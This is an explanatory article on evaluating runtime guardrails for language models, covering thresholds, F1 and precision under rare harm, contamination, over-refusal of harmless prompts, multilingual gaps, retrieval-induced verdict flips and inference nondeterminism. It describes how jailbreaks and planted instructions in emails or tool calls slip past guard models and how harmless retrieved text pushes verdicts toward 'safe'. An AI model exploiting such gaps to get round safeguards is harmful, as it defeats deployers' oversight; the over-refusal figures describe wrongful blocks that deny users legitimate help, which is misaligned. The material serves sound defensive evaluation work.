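# Choosing runtime guardrails for language models: criteria beyond benchmark accuracy

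## What is a runtime guardrail, and what does its accuracy score measure?

A runtime guardrail is a filter outside a large language model (the guarded model) that checks the model's inputs and outputs while people are using it. For each item (a user's prompt, the model's reply, or the model's request to use other software), the guardrail returns a verdict: let it through, block it, or escalate it to a stronger check or a person.

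Companies add guardrails because training a chat model to refuse harmful requests makes refusal likely but not certain. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026), a report from the chip company Exstill, cites an earlier experiment in which simple attacks succeeded every time against a dozen leading models with such training.

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys guardrails against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safety training. It treats a guardrail as a function that takes some content and returns "allow" or "block". The content may be the prompt, the reply or the guarded model's internal state. If the guardrail blocks the content, the system replaces the reply with a stock refusal. An attack then succeeds only if the guardrail allows the content and the guarded model, despite its training, still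 produces something harmful. The guardrail doesn't change the guarded model, so a deployer can replace or retune the guardrail without retraining the model.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer types a question into a shop's support assistant, which can also look up and change orders. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*, part of the documentation for its NeMo Guardrails toolkit, describes the basic sequence. The guardrail first checks the prompt. If it blocks the prompt, the customer gets a refusal and the guarded model never runs. Otherwise, the guarded model writes a reply, the guardrail checks it, and the customer receives either the reply or a refusal.

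Checking the prompt first delays the model's start. NVIDIA therefore also offers a mode that starts the prompt check and the model at the same time, then holds the reply until the check finishes. In NVIDIA's example, 2% of requests are unsafe. For the other 98%, the check can run while the model writes its reply, which avoids the added delay, but the system wastes computation on replies that it later discards.

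Chat products usually show a reply while the model is still writing it, which complicates the second check. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* describes checking the reply in chunks, by default of 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Each check also covers the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk, to avoid missing a sentence split across two chunks. By default, the customer receives each chunk before the guardrail has checked it, so a block cuts off the reply after the customer already has the offending text. If the guardrail is set to check each chunk first, the customer never receives blocked text but waits longer for every chunk.

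Some guardrails check each token of a reply. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a version of the Qwen3Guard safety model that labels the prompt and then every token of the reply as it appears. According to Manohararajah and Thangarasa, Anthropic's output filter for its Claude models also scores replies token by token and stops the reply once the score crosses a set level.

The assistant in this example can also change an order by issuing a tool call, a structured request that another program carries out. A later refusal can't undo the damage from a bad tool call, and text that an assistant reads in a web page or an email may contain planted instructions. In the developer guide to its Agents SDK, OpenAI describes guardrails that attach to a tool and run at every call. One kind runs before the tool executes and can reject the call, and another runs afterwards. According to the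 same guide, when several assistants hand work to one another, the ordinary output guardrail runs only for the last of them. For sensitive actions, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a different control that pauses the run until a person or a policy approves the action.

### The kinds of guardrail

Buyers will find six kinds of guardrail, including these four. Pattern rules compare the text with a fixed list of words or character patterns, such as the format of a phone number or email address. A small encoder classifier converts the text into a list of numbers and uses them to compute a probability for each label. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters, is one example. A guard model is a language model trained specifically to classify content, and it writes out a label. Meta's Llama Guard 4 labels content safe or unsafe, while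 Qwen3Guard has a third label, controversial, for cases in between. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that classifies an item as breaking or complying with a written policy in its prompt. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard falls between a guard model and an LLM judge, since it is a dedicated safety model that reasons from whatever policy the deployer supplies.

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers the guarded model computes internally while it processes text. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use probes on their own models. A company that rents a model through another provider's API usually cannot use them because it has no access to those numbers, as Manohararajah and Thangarasa point out.

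The newest kind is the typed decision model. The caller sends an item with a question and a finite list of possible answers, and the model returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. TypeSafe AI released the first commercial one, Jev, in September 2026, and the company's founder lists guardrails and jailbreak detection among its uses in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026). A competitor followed within a month, as reported in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026). *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviewed 28 papers from the first days after Jev's release and traced most of the format's parts to older classification methods. Jev's clearest gains were in speed and price, and the review found no sign that the typed format by itself makes verdicts more accurate than comparable ways of reading probabilities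 out of a language model.

### Scores, thresholds and verdicts

Many guardrails compute a score for each item, often the probability that it is harmful, and flag the item if the score is at or above a threshold that the deployer or maker chose. Flagged items are blocked or escalated. A guardrail can have many thresholds. For example, *PGuard* (2026), which reads the guarded model's internal states, has one for each category of harm, with separate sets for prompts and replies.

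In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) report counts that illustrate the usual measures. They put Jev in front of a small open model and tested it on 970 labeled prompts. Of these, 720 were harmful, with 520 from the AdvBench collection and 200 from XSTest. The other 250, also from XSTest, were harmless but chosen to sound alarming, such as a question about how best to choke an opponent in judo. With the threshold at 0.50, Jev classified the prompts as follows.

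| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 698 | 22 | 720 |
| Harmless prompts | 24 | 226 | 250 |

The true-positive rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of harmful items that the guardrail flags, here 698 of 720, or 96.9%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 24 of 250, or 9.6%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are actually harmful, here 698 of 722, or 96.7%. Unlike the two rates, precision depends on the mix of harmful and harmless items in the test set. With ten times as many harmless prompts of the same sort, both rates would have stayed the same, but precision would have dropped to about 74%.

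F1 folds precision and the true-positive rate into one number, their harmonic mean. In terms of the table it is twice the correctly blocked items, divided by that same quantity plus both kinds of error:

F1 = (2 × 698) / (2 × 698 + 24 + 22) = 0.968

This formula leaves out the 226 harmless prompts that the guardrail correctly let through. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, includes them and comes to 924 of 970, or 95.3%. Both figures look excellent, even though the guardrail blocked almost one in ten of the harmless prompts. Those prompts were unusually hard, so the guardrail would probably block a smaller share of harmless prompts from ordinary customers.

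None of these measures describes what the user finally receives. The score measures whether the guardrail's decision agrees with the prompt's label. Of the 22 harmful prompts that Jev passed, the guarded model refused five and answered 17. By the study's automatic count, the model also refused three harmless prompts that Jev had passed, which brought the total of harmless prompts refused to 27. Some answers to harmful prompts are also safe. One of the researchers read 40 such answers from the model running without a guardrail and found that six were safe.

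### Moving the threshold

A guardrail's operating point is its pair of true-positive and false-positive rates at a given threshold. At a threshold of zero, the guardrail flags everything, so both rates are 100%. At a threshold above the highest possible score, it flags nothing, so both are zero. Raising the threshold between these extremes generally means fewer wrongful blocks but more missed harm, with no change to the guardrail itself.

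Cognetti and Krishnamachari also tried a threshold of 0.765. Refusals of harmless prompts fell from 27 to 10 out of 250. At both thresholds, three of the refusals came from the guarded model rather than Jev, so Jev's own false-positive rate fell from 9.6% to 2.8%. Answers to harmful prompts rose from 17 to 33 out of 720, so Jev's true-positive rate fell to at most 94.7%.

The effect of changing the threshold depends on the prompts. Jev gave the AdvBench prompts an average score of 0.98, so raising the threshold hardly affected them. The harmful XSTest prompts averaged 0.87, with more of them near the threshold, and the share that got an answer rose from 7.5% to 14.5%. Someone who tested only on AdvBench would have concluded that the threshold barely matters.

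The best threshold depends on the metric. F1 on harmful prompts peaked at a threshold of 0.60. A variant that averages the F1 for harmful and harmless prompts, and also counts the guarded model's own refusals, peaked at 0.74. Neither metric accounts for what a wrongful refusal costs a particular business. A threshold chosen on one sample may also miss its target on another. When the researchers chose one that kept refusals of harmless prompts under 10% on part of their data, the rate on the rest was 14%, though the rest included only about 100 harmless prompts.

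A deployer can also set two thresholds and get three verdicts. In another of the study's configurations, prompts scoring below 0.30 passed, those scoring 0.90 or above were blocked, and the guarded model answered the rest, with Jev reviewing each reply. This configuration refused 10 harmless prompts, the same number as the single threshold of 0.765, but let through 40 answers to harmful prompts, compared with 33 for the single threshold. With better-chosen values, two thresholds did slightly better than one on the same data, but not on the prompts held back for testing. *PGuard* supports a related design, the cascade, in which a lightweight check screens everything and passes what it flags to a stronger check.

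### Fixed test sets

All the figures above come from a static test set, a fixed collection of labeled items that stays the same whatever the guardrail does. Static accuracy, in the broad sense, is any score computed on such a set, including F1. It is the usual basis for comparing guardrails. For example, *NExT-Guard* (2026) reports an average F1 of 90.8 over three sets of prompts, 6.4 points above the best other guardrail that checks text as it streams. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) averages F1 over seven sets of prompts and six of replies.

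Benchmark accuracy is attractive for practical reasons. Once somebody has paid for the labels, a new test costs little more than the computing time. Anyone can run the same items again, compare the results, and rank products by a single average. Researchers sometimes don't need to run the competing guardrails themselves. *Predict, Don't React*, for example, takes its figures for Llama Guard from earlier publications.

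The comparison by Manohararajah and Thangarasa covers 72,229 items from 21 public test sets in six languages. It includes guard models from their own company, Exstill, but every model was run on the same items, and Exstill's did not come first. On English prompts, Qwen3Guard's 4-billion-parameter version had the highest average F1, at 89.9, followed by Exstill's larger guard at 88.9. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard scored 86.3 and Llama Guard 4 scored 75.8.

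Even a simple ranking like this one depends on scoring choices. Qwen3Guard can label content "controversial", and the comparison follows its developers' practice of counting that label as unsafe on some test sets and safe on others, whichever gives the model the better score. Llama Guard 4 has no such label, so it gains nothing from this rule. A deployer has to choose one way to treat the label before traffic arrives.

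The same comparison includes a separate test of a thousand harmless prompts that look toxic. Qwen3Guard's 4-billion-parameter version flagged 82.2% of them and gpt-oss-safeguard 90.5%, while Llama Guard 4, which ranked last on F1, flagged 10.6%. The guardrails therefore rank very differently on this test than on F1. The prompts are the hardest of a much larger collection, so these percentages don't predict how often the guardrails would flag harmless prompts in everyday use.

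Wang and colleagues observe that evaluations concentrate on how well a guardrail stops attacks from particular test sets, and often leave out how much computation it uses and how it affects legitimate users. Their framework also measures the delay and memory use that a guardrail adds, and its false-positive rate. A deployer can also compare how guardrails behave on real traffic, whether they give the same item the same verdict twice, and whether anyone can explain and check a verdict afterwards. Other criteria are how long the slowest checks take, what happens to an item when no verdict arrives, how well the guardrail withstands adaptive attackers (people who change their attempts as they learn about it), and how much each check costs.

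## Why can a guardrail with a high test score still perform badly in use?

A guardrail's score on a fixed test set is a good guide to its performance in use only if the live traffic resembles the test. Live traffic can differ from the test in the kind of prompts, the share that are harmful, the language, and the other text the guardrail receives with a request.

### New prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public guard models on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Of these prompts, 1,300 came from public collections, 800 harmful and 500 harmless. Young wrote the other 145 and labeled all but ten of them harmful. Each model classified every prompt once.

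Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, but it was right on 91.0% of the public prompts and only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suspects contamination, meaning that some test prompts were also in the models' training data. A contaminated test partly measures memorization, so its score is a poor guide to accuracy on new prompts.

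Some of these losses arise simply because a smaller share of the new prompts were harmless (7%, compared with about 38% of the public ones). A guard model that passes nearly everything therefore loses accuracy on the new set even if it is no worse at spotting harm. Young's totals allow a rough estimate of the share of harmful prompts each model caught. The ranges below cover every possible result on the ten new harmless prompts.

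| | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Llama Guard 3 lost 26 points of accuracy but caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts explains its loss. Qwen3Guard, however, caught a far smaller share of the harmful prompts in one set than in the other. Granite-Guardian was consistent, but it caught only half of the harmful prompts in each set and correctly classified only 65.7% of the harmless ones. In about 11% of cases it answered the prompt instead of classifying it, leaving the deployer's software with no label to act on.

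The cause of Qwen3Guard's drop is still unclear. Young acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination, and that the new prompts may differ in kind from the public ones. Many of them put the request in a business or research setting, and some are mild. In one, a customer asks for a late refund because a grandmother has just died, and in another, an apprentice locksmith asks how lockpicking works. Young expected guardrails to refuse such prompts, but a guard model trained to look for violence or weapons is unlikely to flag them. The new set is also small, with a margin of error of about eight points, and Young chose styles of attack that seemed likely to succeed. A better test for contamination would use new prompts that match the public ones in style and severity. If a model still did much worse on the new ones, memorization would be the most likely explanation.

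*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even sharper fall for a detector called protectai-v2, from a perfect F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlaps with public data to 0.000 on one that was new to it. The paper calls this memorization, but a change of task could cause the same fall, because the detector is meant to find planted instructions and the second set consists of plainly worded requests. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) also tested ProtectAI's second-version detector and found that it caught none of the plain harmful requests.

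Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, also showed that a classifier's test score can be too high even when its training data contained none of the test prompts. Fomin trained activation probes on 18 datasets and measured them by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one. When the training and test items came from the same datasets, a probe on the model Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin left out one dataset at a time, training on the others and testing on the missing one, the AUC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop was between 0.080 and 0.165.

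One likely reason is that each dataset has a recognizable style. Most of Fomin's datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a classifier that recognizes an item's source can infer its label. A company's archived emails, for example, were all harmless. A separate classifier identified an item's source dataset 96.6% of the time. Fomin doesn't claim that such shortcuts explain the whole loss in performance, because removing 14 features that looked like shortcuts barely changed the result. Vendors should still tell buyers whether the training and test data came from the same datasets, not just whether the test prompts were in the training data.

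### Other kinds of harm

A guardrail's detection rate can vary widely with the subject. In Young's test, Google's ShieldGemma 2B caught 44.9% of the harmful prompts and Llama Guard 3 1B caught 57.6%. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested the same two models on medical queries, and both blocked more than 98% of the harmful ones. ShieldGemma wrongly blocked only 1.3% of the harmless queries, and Llama Guard 6.4%. OpenAI's moderation service blocked 46% of the harmful medical queries. Young's ranking would therefore badly mislead someone choosing a guardrail for a clinic, and the medical ranking would mislead someone choosing one for a general chatbot.

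A guardrail can also perform worse when a company moves it from chat to an agent, an assistant that uses other software. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of the planted instructions in AgentDojo, a test for agents. Its false-positive rates were similar, at 9% and 10%. The model learned a list of harmful subjects, and a planted instruction to forward an email or move money doesn't have to mention any of them.

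Some harms depend on who is asking. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a study from Mozilla.ai, gives the example of a chatbot that advises a political asylum seeker to contact the embassy of their home country. A generic safety policy would allow that advice, although following it could expose the person to arrest or deportation. Pakzad (2026), in *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, adds that a guardrail can't verify from text alone whether an aid organization exists or a law is still in force. Giving the guardrail web search and other tools might help. When 35 conference participants compared judges with and without such tools, 90% of the verdicts were the same, though the tools caught some factual errors.

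### When harmful requests are rare

Test sets often contain harmful and harmless items in similar numbers, but on most services harmful requests are probably a tiny minority. Suppose a service receives one million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Guardrail A catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Guardrail B catches 85% and wrongly flags 0.05%. Manohararajah and Thangarasa report that Anthropic's system refused the same share of harmless queries, 0.05%, over a month of real traffic.

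| | Guardrail A | Guardrail B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a half-harmful test set | 97% | about 92.5% |
| F1 on the same test set | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Harmful requests caught per day | 95 | 85 |
| Harmless requests wrongly flagged per day | about 10,000 | about 500 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.9% | 14.5% |

A scores better than B on the test set by either measure, but on the live service more than 99 of every 100 of its flags are wrong. If a person spent one minute on each flagged request, A's flags would take 168 hours a day to review and B's less than ten.

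The last row of the table is precision. If p is the share of requests that are harmful, then

precision = (true-positive rate × p) / (true-positive rate × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p))

In this example p is 0.0001, so false positives make up most of the denominator. Halving A's false-positive rate would nearly double its precision, while catching every harmful request would hardly change it.

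A catches ten more harmful requests a day than B, but it also wrongly flags about 9,500 more harmless ones, or roughly 950 for each extra catch. Which guardrail is better depends on how much harm a missed request could do. The extra flags may be acceptable if a missed request could help someone make a weapon, and far too many if the worst outcome is a rude joke. The owner could also raise A's threshold to reduce wrongful flags. A fairer comparison would set both guardrails to the highest rate of wrongful flags the service can tolerate, then count how many harmful requests each one catches.

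Plain accuracy on live traffic wouldn't be enough to judge a guardrail either. Guardrail A would score 99.0% and guardrail B 99.95%, but one that never flags anything would score 99.99%.

Many test sets are also too small to measure a rate as low as B's. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, and a guardrail with a false-positive rate of 0.05% would on average wrongly flag fewer than one of them. As a rule of thumb, if a guardrail flags none of n harmless prompts, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A vendor would therefore need to test about 6,000 harmless prompts without a false positive to support a claim of 0.05% or less. If the vendor tested only 1,000 and none were flagged, the true rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 wrongful flags a day in the example.

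### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Over-refusal benchmarks test for false positives with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. As *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) explains, a prompt may use the word "kill" to mean ending a computer process, and a guardrail that relies on alarming words will block it. OR-Bench is a large collection of such prompts. The comparison by Manohararajah and Thangarasa took its thousand toxic-looking prompts from OR-Bench's "hard-1k" subset.

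The comparison also includes PHTest, another such collection. Manohararajah and Thangarasa use their results to promote their own guard and the chip designed to run it, so the figures for Exstill's models deserve some caution.

| | F1, English prompts | Harmless prompts flagged, PHTest | Harmless prompts flagged, OR-Bench hard-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 89.9 | 23.8% | 82.2% |
| Exstill's larger guard (4B) | 88.9 | 9.8% | 7.2% |
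| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 88.1 | 29.2% | 72.7% |
| Exstill's smaller guard (1.7B) | 88.0 | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 86.3 | 17.8% | 90.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 75.8 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The top two guards differ by one point of F1, but one flags more than ten times as many of the hardest prompts as the other. Results also differ between the two over-refusal tests, with gpt-oss-safeguard flagging fewer prompts than Qwen3Guard on PHTest but more on OR-Bench.

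F1 can hide such differences because the test sets may contain few prompts of this type, or no harmless prompts. Fomin lists HarmBench, one of the seven sets in the English average, as containing only harmful prompts. Qwen3Guard's 4-billion-parameter version and gpt-oss-safeguard both have a perfect F1 on HarmBench prompts, but a guardrail that blocked every prompt would also have a perfect F1 there.

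The F1 column also reflects what Manohararajah and Thangarasa call "best mode", which treats the "controversial" label favorably. This can raise the scores of both Exstill's guards and Qwen3Guard, since they all use that label.

Ordinary prompts should cause fewer false alarms than those in over-refusal benchmarks such as OR-Bench. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 2.2% of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts and 1.37% of 805 prompts from AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary instructions. Even the lower rate would mean 13,700 wrongful blocks per million harmless requests. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a setup with an 8-billion-parameter guard model left 35% of 400 OR-Bench prompts unanswered, though this count includes refusals by the guarded model itself. The two studies' rates can't be compared because they used different models, samples and ways of counting. Over-refusal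 benchmarks are useful mainly for comparing guardrails on identical prompts.

### Other languages

A guardrail's English score may not hold in another language. In the Exstill comparison, Llama Guard 4's F1 on prompts fell from 75.8 in English to 56.3 across French, Spanish, Portuguese, German and Chinese. The score of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard fell only from 89.9 to 88.3. Large losses are therefore avoidable in these languages, which all have plenty of text to train on.

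Guardrails perform worse in languages with less training data. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) began with questions written by experts in six African countries, including health workers, teachers and lawyers. The researchers used language models to turn the questions into safety policies and conversations, then translated both into ten African languages. Each guardrail had to decide whether the assistant in a conversation had broken the policy.

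| | F1, all in English | F1, African-language conversation and English policy | F1, all in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |

The larger gpt-oss-safeguard lost 43 points when everything, including the policy, was in an African language, and keeping the policy in English recovered most of that loss. A company that serves Hausa or Zulu speakers might do better with this model by leaving the policy in English. PolyGuard, which was trained on many languages, had a steady score, but one that few deployers would accept.

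Translation errors may account for some of these losses. Abdullahi and colleagues used Google Translate and removed poor translations with an automatic quality score, but native speakers checked only 20 examples in each of four languages. Qwen3Guard scored low in English for a different reason: it checks for fixed categories of harm, while these conversations test compliance with specific policies.

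In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), a study of requests to write misinformation, Llama Guard 3 flagged fewer than 10% of the prompts in Igbo, while the rates in other languages often exceeded 30% to 50%. The models that guardrails protect seem to have improved faster than guardrails. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older test of harmful prompts with 13 models from 2025 and 2026. For the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the rate of unsafe replies in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese was within one percentage point of the rate in widely used languages. In those languages, a guardrail may perform poorly even when the model it protects performs well.

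A guardrail's scores can change when the same policy is written in a different language. In the Mozilla.ai study, three guardrails scored 60 replies from each of three chat models against a policy in English and against the same policy in Farsi. Scores from Glider, which uses a 0-to-4 scale, changed by at least two points in 36% to 53% of cases, depending on the chat model. Scores from FlowJudge, which uses a 1-to-5 scale, changed that much in at most 3.3% of cases. According to the study, this may be because FlowJudge is lenient in both languages, since it tended to score replies higher than a bilingual human did. Each of these two guardrails ran only once, so some of Glider's changes could be random.

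### Retrieved documents

Many assistants search a collection of documents and add what they find to the user's question before the model answers. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Test sets usually contain the question alone, but in use the guardrail may receive the documents too.

In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) measured how adding harmless text affects the verdicts of three versions of Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models prompted to act as guardrails. Each guardrail judged 6,795 harmful questions from seven benchmarks twice, once alone and once with five harmless Wikipedia passages. The passages changed the verdict in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of those changes were from a correct "unsafe" to "safe". The share of harmful questions judged safe rose by 7.3 percentage points. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable.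 Its verdict changed in 24% of cases, and about nine in ten of those changes were for the worse.

The researchers also tested guardrails on replies, changing only whether the guardrail received the documents with the question. The verdict changed in 8.4% of cases. The replies had no ready-made labels, so the researchers checked 150 of the changed verdicts by hand and judged that 64% of them had changed for the worse. All the guardrails ran at temperature 0, which reduces random variation between runs but doesn't always remove it.

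A single document changed many verdicts, and adding more had little further effect. Random passages also changed verdicts, less often than relevant passages for some guardrails but more often for Llama Guard 4. The length and subject of the documents are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the changes.

She and colleagues repeated the test with 1,569 harmless questions from XSTest and OR-Bench's hard subset. About 14% of the verdicts changed, but this time most changes were corrections and the false-positive rate fell. This points to a different explanation, that encyclopedia text seems to push verdicts toward "safe" whatever the question is. A deployer who looked only at false positives would conclude that retrieval had improved the guardrail.

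Neither remedy tested worked well. Asking the larger gpt-oss model to reason longer reduced the changes by only about 0.5 points on questions and 1.5 on replies. Telling the guardrails to ignore the documents reduced the number of changes in several cases, but for four of the five, a larger share of the changes on questions was then for the worse. A simpler approach is to check the user's question before adding the documents, which matches the conditions of the original test. The documents then need a separate check because they may contain planted instructions.

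### What a fixed test is still good for

Static accuracy is still useful, because most of the failures above come from testing on the wrong items, and a deployer can choose better ones. A fixed test remains a necessary first step if the items are recent and come from the service's own traffic, and if the guardrail runs at the threshold it will have in use. Such a test takes little effort and quickly rules out hopeless candidates. One community version of Llama Guard in Young's study caught only 4.5% of harmful prompts, which is too few for any gain in speed or price to make up for.

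The deployer should test the guardrail on inputs in the form they will have in production, with any retrieved documents attached and in the languages customers use. It should report true-positive and false-positive rates separately for each language and each kind of harm, because an average can hide a failure in a small group. Fomin found that the best threshold varied widely between datasets, so a value that a vendor tuned on public data may be wrong for a particular service.

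The false-positive rate is the easier of the two to measure on live traffic. When harm is rare, nearly every flag is a false alarm, so the share of all requests that the guardrail flags is a close estimate of the false-positive rate, and measuring it requires no labels. In the invented example, A flags 1.009% of all requests and its false-positive rate is 1%.

Measuring missed harm takes more work because a random sample of 10,000 requests from the same service would contain, on average, one harmful request. The deployer has to look for harmful examples elsewhere, such as in user complaints, past incidents, requests that scored just below the threshold, or new prompts written for the purpose. Such a collection is never fully representative, so the true-positive rate will always be less certain than the false-positive rate. The collection also needs regular replacement because the traffic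 and the models change.

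## Will the same request get the same verdict every time?

A guardrail can pass a prompt and then block the identical prompt a minute later, even if the deployer has changed nothing. The risk depends on the kind of guardrail, how close the prompt's score is to the threshold, and how many other people are using the same server.

"The same result" can mean three things. Two runs have bit-identical output if every number and word matches exactly. They have an identical verdict if both reach the same decision, even if the scores or explanations differ. A verdict is stable across versions if it stays the same after an update to the model, the software that runs it, or the hardware.

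Most deployers need only identical verdicts. Bit-identical output is a stricter and more expensive target. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) suggests comparing two results only on the properties that later steps use. If a guardrail blocks at 0.60, scores of 0.912 and 0.915 are equivalent by that standard, because both lead to a block. If the deployer also files the judge's written explanation as evidence, the wording matters too.

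### Where the variation comes from

The simplest source of varying verdicts is sampling. At each step, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next, and converts the logits into probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If an LLM judge gives "unsafe" a probability of 90% and "safe" 10% at temperature 1, it would pass the item about one time in ten. At temperature 0, the software always takes the token with the highest logit, so the judge should block the item every time. Guardrails that compare a probability with a threshold, such as encoder classifiers and typed decision models, don't draw tokens.

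Some variation remains even without sampling, because computers round numbers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post from the AI research company Thinking Machines Lab, explains how. A computer that keeps only three digits would add 1,230 and 23.4 and store 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Real computers keep more digits but round in the same way, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0 on an ordinary computer, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. In one demonstration, adding the same eight numbers in different orders produced 102 different totals.

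A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every layer, and the order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together, as a batch. The small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide the sums among the processor's cores in a way that depends partly on the size of the batch. Each core can work through whole sums when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so a kernel may split one sum across several cores and combine the parts at the end, which gives a slightly different total.

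The same request can get different results because the batch size changes with how many requests other users send at that moment. The text of those requests doesn't leak into it. A common explanation is that the results vary because processor cores finish in a different order each time, but Thinking Machines Lab shows that this is wrong for language models, since the same multiplication on the same data gave exactly the same result 1,000 times in a row.

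The effect is visible in long outputs. The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

Different hardware or software can also change the arithmetic. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and type of graphics processors (GPUs) affect a model's responses. A hosting company could therefore change some borderline verdicts by moving a guardrail to newer machines, even if the model stays the same.

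Vendors can cause larger changes by retraining or replacing a model without changing its name. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark of guardrails, compared some of its results with a run from about six months earlier. For one NVIDIA guard model, the detection rate had risen by 1.2 points on prompts and fallen by 3.2 points on replies, while repeated runs in the later test varied by only about 0.1 points. Rounding is therefore unlikely to explain the changes, though the cause could be the hosting or test setup rather than the model itself. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) cites research that compares outputs over time to catch providers that secretly substitute a cheaper model. A customer who tries this has to know how much the outputs vary when the model hasn't changed.

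### When a small change flips a verdict

Most rounding differences are far too small to affect a decision. For a guardrail that writes a label, the deciding quantity is the gap between the logits of the two leading answers. Suppose rounding can move any logit by at most ε. In the worst case the leader drops by ε and the runner-up rises by ε, so they can swap places only if the gap is no larger than 2ε. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, use this rule to find the steps at risk. For a guardrail with a score and a threshold, only the score moves, so the condition has no factor of two:

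a written label can flip only if (leading logit − second logit) ≤ 2ε

a thresholded verdict can flip only if |score − threshold| ≤ ε, where ε is now the largest shift in the score

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often this happens in a small Qwen model with half a billion parameters. At each of 32,640 steps through fixed texts, they compared the model's top choice when it processed the text alone with its top choice when the text was in a batch of 32. The top choice changed at 62 steps (0.19%). All 62 had a logit gap below 0.05, compared with only 4.3% of all steps. As a control, they ran every text alone a second time, and nothing changed.

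In a separate run comparing number formats, 320 of the 32,640 choices changed with bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. Only 45 changed with float16, a more precise 16-bit format, and none changed with 32-bit numbers. By the rule of thumb used earlier for false positives, seeing no changes is still compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.01%.

These were changes in the next token of ordinary text, not in guardrail verdicts. Chu and colleagues found similar rates, between 0.3% and 1.3% of steps, for five larger models on math and coding problems. A guardrail's rate could be higher or lower, depending on how many of the items it checks are borderline.

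The length of the output also matters. A guard model that writes a one-word label has one step at which rounding can change the answer. An LLM judge that first writes 200 tokens of reasoning adds 200 more such steps. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of flipping, at least one would flip in 63% of cases. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, where answers averaged only about 120 tokens, 54% differed somewhere between the two batch sizes. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) reran 350 requests on a busier server and found that most replies had almost nothing in common, position by position, after the first changed token. The judge may still reach the same verdict through different reasoning, but each change in the reasoning is another chance for the verdict to change.

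If a guardrail returns a probability, that probability varies most between identical requests when it is near 0.5. With two possible answers, the probability p depends only on the difference between their logits, and a small change in that difference changes p by about p(1 − p) times as much. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Fu and colleagues confirmed the pattern by running each prompt 50 times on four models and four types of processor. Token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed.

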